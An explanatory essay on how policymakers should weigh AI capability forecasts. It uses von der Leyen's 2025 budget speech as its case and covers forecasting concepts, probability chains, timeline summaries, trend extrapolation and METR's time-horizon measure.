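# Forecasts of advanced AI as a basis for policy: how to weigh predictions that rest on one disruptive premise

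## What these forecasts are and how they reach policy

Forecasts of advanced AI predict what AI systems will be able to do by some date, and usually also how this will affect jobs, growth, tax revenue or security. Many of them depend on a single assumed technological event, the *premise*, such as AI doing most cognitive work by 2030. Large conclusions about unemployment or growth follow fairly easily from the premise, but most of them no longer follow if it is removed. Governments now encounter such forecasts when they draw up budgets, labour policy and technology law. A speech in Brussels in 2025 is an unusually well-documented case.

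On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, used her speech at the annual EU budget conference to call for a more flexible budget. The EU plans its spending in seven-year blocks. Negotiators designed the current one in 2019 and 2020 and fixed from the start where 90 percent of the money would go. Less than 4 percent was flexible. Her first example of why this was too rigid was AI. When the budget was designed, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", whereas the new expectation was "already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She added that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, then moved on to floods and heatwaves. She gave no source for either date and did not explain what she meant by human reasoning.

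Eighteen months earlier, von der Leyen had been more careful. She told the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason" (*Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*, 2023). She noted that some people said five years and others disagreed. She also asked for independent scientists with the resources to evaluate AI.

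The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out where "next year" had come from. Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reports that the Commission eventually handed over the quotations behind the line. They came from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, all of whom have a commercial interest in the forecast.

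On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking her to withdraw the statement. It had 73 signatories that day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) put the number at more than 200. Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the letter. The signatories called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", as quoted in a Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). They also wanted the Commission to check the marketing claims of AI products and seek impartial scientific evidence.

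The Commission did not retract its comment. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only observing that progress had been faster than older forecasts had predicted. The spokesperson said, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios."

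### Why neither side can be scored

Even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to decide who had been right, because "human reasoning" and "approach" are both vague. If "human reasoning" means doing well in written examinations, AI had reached it before von der Leyen spoke, but the date is quite different if it means learning an unfamiliar office job over a few weeks and coping when things go wrong. "Approach" adds to the difficulty because a technology can approach a level for decades without reaching it.

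The wording also changed as others repeated the remark. MLex summarised von der Leyen as claiming that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning. Combs described a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. A post on the forum LessWrong is titled *President of European Commission expects human level AI*. The spokesperson then denied any prediction of human-level AI, which was accurate but did not retract the actual sentence about "approaching" it.

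The critics' position has the same problem. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*, the signatories held that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. Nobody can check that claim without knowing which data would count as support. Their complaint about procedure is stronger. A public authority that regulates AI companies should not accept a date from the heads of those companies without an independent check, even if the date later proves accurate.

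In November 2026, within the period von der Leyen had given, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Neither she nor the signatories had said in 2025 whether "reasoning" meant solving hard problems with checkable answers or having the all-round judgement of a competent adult. If it meant the first, it is fair to say that her sentence was too timid and the signatories were far too dismissive. Judging her forecast by the second meaning would require other evidence.

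A milder reading, also on the LessWrong page, is that she was just moving towards shorter timelines based on what experts were telling her, and not really making a prediction. That is close to the Commission's own defence, and it may well be what she intended. But to judge a claim that expectations have moved, readers would still need to know whose expectations they were and what probabilities those people gave before and after.

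### The terms

Most of the confusion in this exchange comes from a few distinctions that forecasters have names for.

A *forecast* is a claim about the future that events can show to be right or wrong. A good one states an event, a deadline and a probability. In May 2025 an official could have written a narrower and much more useful sentence than von der Leyen's: "There is a 10 percent chance that by 31 December 2026 an AI system will have helped to solve one of the open Millennium Prize problems." These are seven famous questions in mathematics, six of which, including the Riemann hypothesis, were unsolved at the time.

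A *scenario* is a description of a course of events, which need not be the most likely one and may have no probability attached. A finance ministry might ask what would happen to income tax receipts if AI took over most clerical work within three years. Like a fire drill, the exercise can be worth doing even if everyone involved thinks the event is improbable. "We expect this to happen" is the language of a forecast, while "preparing for different scenarios" is the language of a scenario. The Commission moved from the first to the second when challenged. This matters because a forecast requires evidence that the event will probably happen, while a scenario only has to be possible and important.

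A *conditional forecast* predicts what happens if the premise holds, for example, "If AI does most clerical work by 2030, income tax receipts will fall by 10 percent." An *unconditional forecast* averages the outcomes with and without the premise, weighted by their probability. An analyst who gives the premise a 20 percent chance, and expects no change in receipts otherwise, would forecast an average fall of 2 percent. (These figures are invented.) Newspapers often print a conditional forecast without the "if", so readers mistake the 10 percent for an unconditional forecast.

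In November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint to von der Leyen. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports that one of its recommendations is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5 percent to 15 percent by 2030. One way to start estimating how likely that is would be to look at how similar targets fared in the past. The set of past cases that someone accepts as similar is the *reference class*, and the share of them that succeeded is the *base rate*. Suppose that 2 of 20 earlier plans to triple Europe's world share of some industry succeeded. The base rate is then 10 percent. If the analyst instead picks large European construction programmes, and 12 of 20 of those met their goals, the base rate is 60 percent. The estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of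 class, which is a serious difficulty for AI because people who disagree about the technology tend to disagree about what it resembles.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an official gives a 10 percent chance to each of 50 events and about 5 of them happen, the official is well calibrated at that level. If 20 happen, the official was badly overconfident that they would not. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. A single surprise shows very little, because events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten.

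Calibration alone is not enough to make a forecaster useful. Someone who looks up how often it rains in Brussels and gives that same percentage every morning will be calibrated over the years and no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The usual measure of accuracy, the *Brier score*, also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. To compute it for a yes-or-no question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The official who gave 10 percent to the Millennium Prize question would score

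(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81,

which is poor, since 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Had no proof arrived, the same forecast would have scored 0.01. Answering 50 percent to everything earns 0.25 each time, so a forecaster whose average over many questions is above 0.25 would have done better by shrugging. (Some researchers add up the errors on both the "yes" and the "no" side, which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies need a check before anyone compares them.)

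A *superforecaster* is a person with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. For example, a superforecaster might have answered several hundred questions like "Will the European Central Bank cut interest rates before 1 July?" and earned one of the lowest average Brier scores in the field. Being an expert does not by itself make someone a superforecaster, and none of the three executives behind the Commission's sentence appeared there because of such a forecasting record.

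*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI that raised yearly growth of the world economy from about 3 percent to 30 percent would qualify. Proving famous theorems would not be enough if offices, farms and hospitals carried on much as before. The term is less precise than a forecaster would like, but unlike "human reasoning", it is defined by effects that statisticians can measure, whether or not a machine thinks as people do.

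### Three questions for a planner

These terms let a planner separate three questions that the budget speech combined: whether and when the technology will arrive, what follows if it does, and what a government should do now.

The first two questions call for forecasts, and the second forecast is conditional. It concerns how firms, workers, courts and electricity grids would respond, and an expert on neural networks may know little about any of these. The third question calls for a decision, which depends on the answers to the first two, on costs, and on some view of which mistakes would be worse. Two ministers who agree about when AI will arrive can still disagree about what to spend.

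Von der Leyen went straight from the first question to the third. She gave a date for AI reaching human reasoning and concluded that the EU's budget should be flexible, without saying what such machines would do to the EU's economy. Her conclusion holds even if the date is wrong. Her speech also covered the pandemic, an earthquake in Croatia and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a budget that can respond to those can also respond to AI, whether it arrives sooner or later than she predicted. The AI forecast therefore added little to the case for this policy.

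Other policies depend more heavily on the premise. Shrishak and Birhane point to the Commission's AI Continent plan, where officials write that the next generation of models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" (loosely, AI that matches people across most mental work). They also object to an EU ambition to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years, and note that data centres already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Their other example, an in-house AI tool for the Commission, costs about 7 million euros over three years, which is little for an institution of that size. A mistaken premise could be far more expensive for the data centres. Still, demand for ordinary AI services might fill them even without general intelligence, and Shrishak and Birhane do not show how much of the plan would fail without it.

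By 2026, AI companies and EU policymakers were in closer contact. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down on AI that improves itself. If the people building the technology thought so, she argued, "then we should be too". The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main AI laboratories on how Europe can support their efforts to "pace the frontier". Chief executives' statements, which had supported a case for looser budgets in 2025, now supported one for slower development. Officials have meanwhile started to look for other evidence. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside researchers, including the evaluation group METR, to build tools for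 judging the risks of powerful models. This meets part of the scientists' request, but the tools concern what models can do to people, not when models will reason like humans.

The pace of AI also influenced Snabe's blueprint. He had planned a conventional report for March 2027 but delivered early because, he said, the technology was moving too fast to wait. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists ten initiatives, each with a vision for 2030 and steps to take within twelve months. Snabe thinks Europe is far behind the United States and China in developing AI but can still gain a great deal from using it, so his case depends less on a future breakthrough than on how quickly hospitals and factories adopt what exists. His most quoted line, reported by B.T. and translated from Danish, is that Europe has "about 12 to 18 months" to build momentum. As worded,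 this has the same defect as the sentence from 2025, because an observer in the summer of 2028 could not tell whether Europe had missed the window.

People who believe that AI is moving much faster than planners once thought have still asked for different kinds of budget. In the negotiations over EU spending for 2028 to 2034, von der Leyen cited that belief when she asked governments to leave more of the money uncommitted. In October 2026, 59 scientists, entrepreneurs and business leaders who shared it published an open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), asking governments to secure the money for AI now. They warned that "what is not secured in this budget will not exist before 2035".

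## How a conclusion depends on one premise

The EU budget has too many parts to show clearly how much of a plan depends on a belief about AI, so this section uses a smaller example with invented numbers. A regional grid planner must decide how much electricity to provide for in 2035. The planner expects demand of 100 units if AI stays about as useful as it is now, and 400 if AI takes over most cognitive work and companies fill the region with data centres to run it. The planner gives the second premise a probability of 20 percent.

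### Two worlds and their average

Written as a formula, the unconditional forecast is:

E[X] = p · E[X | premise] + (1 − p) · E[X | no premise]

X is the quantity to forecast, here demand in 2035, and E[X] is its expected value, the average over everything that might happen. The vertical bar means "given that", so E[X | premise] is the average over only those futures in which the premise holds. The probability of the premise is p, which leaves 1 − p for its failure. For the planner:

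0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 100 = 160

Demand will almost certainly not be 160. A grid built for 160 would have 60 units of unused capacity in the more likely case and be 240 units short in the other.

An insurer with thousands of unrelated policies can charge the average loss because the claims roughly even out. Grid planners' errors would not even out, because the premise would come true in every region at once. If ten planners each built for 160, they would all build too much or all build too little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios and not as "point estimates to optimize around". A grid planner following this advice would report the 100, the 400 and the 20 percent separately.

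How much of the planner's uncertainty comes from AI? The usual measure of uncertainty is the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the *standard deviation*. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 without the premise and 100 with it, because nobody knows how many data centres would come. The law of total variance splits the total in two:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | S)] + Var(E[X | S])

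S records whether the premise holds. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after someone had learned S. The second comes from the gap between the two worlds. With μ₁ and σ₁ for the mean and standard deviation if the premise holds, and μ₀ and σ₀ if it fails, this becomes:

Var(X) = p·σ₁² + (1 − p)·σ₀² + p(1 − p)·(μ₁ − μ₀)²

0.2 × 100² + 0.8 × 10² + 0.2 × 0.8 × 300² = 2,000 + 80 + 14,400 = 16,480

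The gap accounts for 14,400 of the 16,480, or about 87 percent. A better estimate of ordinary household demand could reduce the total by at most 80. A reader more sceptical about AI, who sets p at 2 percent instead of 20, would get a much smaller total, but the premise would still account for about 86 percent of it.

A neighbouring region has few sites for data centres, a steelworks that may close, and drivers who may or may not switch to electric cars. Its planner also gives the premise a 20 percent chance, and expects 100 units without it (standard deviation 50) and 130 with it (standard deviation 60). The gap between the two forecasts contributes 144 of the total variance of 2,864, or about 5 percent. Learning for certain whether the premise is true would still leave, on average, 95 percent of the variance, so the planner would do better to find out whether the steelworks will close.

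The same arithmetic applies to disagreements between people. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less about how quickly such AI would arrive.

### Crossing out the premise

Few policy papers report standard deviations. A rougher way to test how much a paper's conclusions depend on one premise is to replace that premise with whatever one would otherwise expect and check which conclusions still follow.

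Say the planner's report recommends replacing some forty-year-old transformers, buying land for a substation, and ordering a 300-unit gas plant. Without the premise, the operator should still replace the transformers, because they are wearing out anyway, but the case for the plant fails. The land is in between, because the operator could resell it at a modest loss. The plant may still be a good choice, but to justify it the planner has to do two things that the transformers don't require: defend the 20 percent figure and compare it with the break-even probability (the chance of the premise above which the plant is worth its cost). Von der Leyen's flexible budget, like the transformer replacement, had other reasons behind it, since floods and wars supported it too.

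A premise can be implicit in a growth rate, a "baseline" or the forecast date itself, so crossing it out has to be thorough. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, acknowledged in a mid-2026 update that it had not been clear about what its dates meant. Its documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The group now states that its dates are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This is a reasonable forecast to make, but a government considering whether to slow AI down should not read it as a prediction of what will happen, because it assumes the government will decide not to.

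A premise such as "AI does most cognitive work by 2030" also contains several claims that a reader can remove separately: that AI will do this work at all, that it will do so by 2030, and that it will do most of it. For a pension fund with payments due in 2065, it matters mainly whether AI will do the work. A grid planner needs to know when, because a power line takes years to build. For a finance ministry, the share may matter most, since it could manage the loss of income tax on a tenth of clerical work, but losing it on nine tenths would be a crisis.

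People easily mistake a forecast of how much AI will do, or by when, for a forecast of whether it will be disruptive at all. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) likely to arrive eventually and expected "stunning advancements" within twenty years, although they sound like sceptics in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Their estimate is so low because they required AI to do nearly all valuable work for under 25 dollars an hour, and to be deployed at scale by 2043. A superhuman system that cost too much would not count, nor would self-driving vehicles that replaced every human driver. AI could therefore disrupt the labour market by 2043 even if their estimate is right, so the figure is not evidence that it won't.

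### Chains of premises

The planner's 400 units need several things to happen. AI has to become capable of most office work, firms have to buy it, developers have to choose this region for their data centres, and the builders have to finish by 2035. If each step has a probability of 0.7 and the steps are independent, the chance of all four is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

But the steps are probably not independent. The general rule uses the probability of each step *given that the earlier ones have happened*:

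P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A and B) · P(D | A and B and C)

Firms have much more reason to buy AI that can do most office work than to buy the AI they have now, and developers are more likely to build, and to build fast, when customers are eager. If the planner keeps 0.7 for the first step but raises the others to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.45. Expected demand rises from 172 units to about 236, although the planner has not changed the estimate for the technology itself.

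Conditioning can also push a step down. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that progress towards AGI would alarm governments, so they made regulation and war *more* likely in the worlds where the earlier steps succeeded. Their chain has ten steps:

| Step, by 2043 and given the steps above it | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
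| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent, and it stays low even if some of the estimates are raised. A reader who thinks that events since 2023 have all but settled the two software steps, and gives each 95 percent, still gets only 1.5 percent. To pass 10 percent, the ten estimates would need a typical value of about 80 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this difficulty, writing that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

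### Stories that seem too likely, chains that come out too low

Adding a second claim to a forecast can never make the forecast more probable, because every future in which both claims are true is also one in which the first is true. People often judge the more detailed forecast to be more probable, an error psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension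 together.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people make this error because they see one event as a cause of the other. After reading about the invasion, people tend to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be *after* an invasion, and that higher figure raises their estimate for the pair. To test this, they asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55, 58 percent wrongly chose the second. When the question instead gave the age of a different, unrelated man, which removed the causal link, 29 percent made the error.

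Added detail can make a forecast about AI seem more plausible in the same way. "Unemployment reaches 15 percent by 2031" sounds like a guess. If the writer adds that a cheap office agent goes on sale in 2028 and the big accountancy firms stop hiring graduates, the forecast sounds more like knowledge but is less probable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes this point in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he invites readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds.

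A fair objection to the Istanbul result is that the two groups were different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. The first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case the second group learned something useful from the story. But a forecaster who learns of a new route to a diplomatic break should raise the estimate for *any* break, and that estimate should still be at least as high as the one for a break by way of Poland.

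As *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when the questions use frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had already found something similar. In another version of the heart attack question, 65 percent of students made the error when they estimated percentages, compared with 25 percent when they estimated how many men out of 100, and 11 percent when they also estimated the number of men over 55 first. A ministry could copy the method by asking in how many of 100 possible futures unemployment reaches 15 percent, and in how many of those office agents came first. This would make the answers consistent with one another, but it can't make them accurate because the ministry has no data on these futures.

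Detailed forecasts are still useful, as long as readers don't mistake a scenario's vividness for its probability. Eli Lifland, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a specific hypothesis can be valuable even when it is improbable. Tversky and Kahneman make a similar point about inflation, where a forecast of 6 to 9 percent may be more useful than one of 3 to 12 percent, although the wider range is more likely to be right.

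Splitting a claim into steps can make it look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at no more than 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets were at 75 percent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to explain Yudkowsky's diagnosis. Forecasters forget to condition each stage on the earlier ones, or they try to but adjust far too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than seeing it happen. They overlook other routes to the outcome (Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in the sixth stage never took place). They also favor middling probabilities,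 so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look impossible.

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any error must come from the numbers or the list of stages. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he calls the whole approach a "doomed methodology". Jeff Kaufman, whose own estimate in stages Yudkowsky had criticised, replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that two examples are weak grounds for condemning a method. He notes that businesses use it with decent results to estimate what share of potential customers will complete each step to a purchase. His reply is good, but a business can measure each step on real customers, and a forecaster of AGI mostly can't. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders checked their chain for missing routes and unconditional probabilities and found neither. Those checks would not catch a preference for middling numbers, and six of their ten estimates lie between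 40 and 70 percent.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that advocates of a premise can make the opposite mistake by listing many separate routes to it and adding up their probabilities. Eight routes at 10 percent each seem to give 80 percent. If the routes are independent, the correct total is 57 percent, because some futures contain more than one of them. If the true figure for each route is 5 percent, the total is 34 percent. In either case, it is sensible to estimate the final outcome directly as well and, if the two answers are far apart, to look for the step or route responsible.

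### Which year to quote

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive loses a lot of information when it is reduced to one year. Most of these forecasts are lopsided because AI cannot arrive before today but could take decades or never come. For example, a forecaster might give 30 percent to 2028, 25 percent to 2030, 20 percent to 2035, 20 percent to 2060 and 5 percent to never.

The *mode*, or most likely year, is 2028. A planner who hears "2028" will hurry, and will probably feel misled if AI has not arrived by 2029, although the forecaster gave a 70 percent chance of that. The *median*, the year by which the chance reaches one half, is 2030. It is the best of the three for comparing forecasters, but it is the same whether the remaining probability falls in 2031 or in 2060.

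*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains that the mean arrival date is infinite or undefined if "never" has any probability. Forecasters can avoid this by averaging only over the futures in which AI arrives. Here that gives about 2037, a year to which the forecaster gave no probability. If the 2060 outcome moves to 2160, this mean jumps to 2058, and a planner who relied on it would relax even though the next thirty years had become no safer.

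In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but the forecast gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80 percent of the distribution runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks almost anyone who heard this summarized as "four years" would take it to mean three to five.

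According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers confused these measures in early 2026. They reported that the group had pushed back its prediction, but compared its old mode with a newer median-based figure. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. But the reports started counting from 2027, which was not his median when the scenario came out.

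A planner usually needs to know the chance that the premise will come true before the project is ready. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term: 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for everything later. If the grid operator ordered a power line now and expected it in January 2033, Kokotajlo's figures would imply a 63 percent chance that the AI would arrive first. Ord forecasts a somewhat different milestone, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of technological progress. His median is 2038, so by his forecast the line would more likely than not be ready before the AI.

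## Extrapolating a trend

Forecasters who put a date on advanced AI usually start with *trend extrapolation*, which projects a measured quantity forward on the assumption that what produced its past growth will continue. If electricity use in the grid planner's region has risen by 3 percent a year for twenty years, the planner forecasts another 3 percent for next year, without needing to know who is buying which appliance.

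Extrapolation works only if the process behind the growth stays stable, which it would not if the steelworks closed. The measure also has to keep the same definition. If the operator began counting rooftop solar power in 2020, the figures before and after that year would measure different things. The inputs have to keep growing too. A region that grew by building houses on farmland will slow down when the farmland runs out, even if its growth has been steady until then.

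Nobody can tell from the trend line alone whether these conditions will last. But researchers have tested how accurate forecasts would have been if people had simply extended past trends.

### How fast the errors grow

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The generalised *Moore's law* is that the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They modelled each as a *random walk with drift*:

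yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock. Suppose a silicon shortage makes solar panels unusually expensive this year. A forecaster who fits a straight line through the whole record expects the cost to return to the line. A forecaster who uses a random walk starts from this year's cost and applies the usual percentage fall, so every past shock stays in the forecast and future shocks accumulate.

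If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

Ξ(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the technology's yearly variance, where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ inside the bracket comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/m comes from getting the slope slightly wrong, a mistake that grows with every year. With five past changes, Ξ is 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 60 for ten years ahead, so the typical error (the square root) is five times as large. With sixteen past changes, the ten-year figure falls from 60 to about 19. Once a forecaster looks further ahead than the record goes back, the error in the slope becomes the larger of the two terms.

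Farmer and Lafond checked this by hindcasting. They made 6,391 forecasts for horizons of up to twenty years, each using only the data available by some past year, and compared them with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies. But the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be with independent shocks, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond had to adjust the model for this.

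They then used the adjusted model on solar panels, which had fallen in price by about 10 percent a year since 1980 and cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Their numbers imply a median price of about 15 cents in 2030. Even with 33 years of data showing a steady trend, they also imply a 5 percent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

Some of the trends in the data did break. Farmer and Lafond included those breaks when they measured forecast errors, and concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is good evidence for extrapolation, but it covers only technologies that turned out to improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A planner in 1970 faced a harder task,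 because without the full record they could not have known to leave nuclear power out.

### Time, production and expert opinion

Under Moore's law, cost falls at a steady rate over time. Under *Wright's law*, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that both can be true. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent and total production doubles every two years, the cost falls 20 percent every two years, and Moore's law fits perfectly. If production then slows so that doubling takes four years, Wright's law implies that the cost will fall more slowly too, while an extrapolation by date will still show a 20 percent fall every two years.

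If the cost of solar panels falls with production (Wright's law), government subsidies bring cheap panels sooner, but if it falls with time (Moore's law), the government can just wait. The data hardly distinguish the two laws. A 2013 comparison by Béla Nagy and colleagues found that "Wright's law produces the best forecasts, but Moore's law is not far behind", as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also gave Wright's law only a slight advantage. It found that when one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

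The obvious alternative is to ask experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from structured interviews with experts, and others from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. The models' medians were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. This fits wider evidence that simple trend rules often beat individual forecasters. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

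Both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to structural change across the energy sector, as new policies and market forces pushed costs down faster than the past record implied. On that explanation, the process behind the trend was not stable. The team also warned, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that it had studied a single period and technologies whose costs move together. Six underestimates under those conditions are closer to one independent observation than to six.

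### METR's time horizon

The AI trend that people use most in policy arguments comes from METR, the evaluation group that the European Commission later hired. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the measure as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

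METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on a set of tasks. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, with six independent runs for each, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

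P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. For an invented agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 1, it would be 80 percent on a half-hour task and 20 percent on an eight-hour one.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run on its own, since agents usually finish much faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks around that length, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

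In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with the best public models reaching 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

An exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, the curve for growth that speeds itself up. METR did not use an S-shaped curve, which would eventually flatten, because it had seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, and METR notes that tiny differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings. The fit is therefore good evidence of how growth has gone over the past few years, but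 it provides almost no evidence about where growth will stop.

### From 27 hours to a working month

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes

log₂(160 / 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 9 months, until August 2027. At the old rate of seven months, it would take about 18, until May 2028. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes a similar projection for the software industry, using 167 hours, and describes it as an extrapolation if the trend continues. Whether the trend will continue is most of what anyone would want to know, and the projection doesn't establish that.

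The comparison between the two rates is also shakier than it looks, because METR changed its tasks in between. It had to, since the older set had so few long tasks that METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much such a change can matter. In January 2026 the group expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while one version of GPT-4 lost 57 percent, although neither model had changed. With the old models lower and the new ones higher, the trend became steeper. These are the doubling times in days:

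| Models released | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 (original scores for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The starting year affects the estimated doubling time even more than the tasks do. On the original tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was already 109 days, or 3.6 months, so the faster rate is not just a product of the latest task set. Anyone who concludes from "seven months in 2025" and "3.6 months in 2026" that progress suddenly doubled in speed is partly comparing a long record with a short one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the two sets share 155 tasks, so the January revision is not independent confirmation either.

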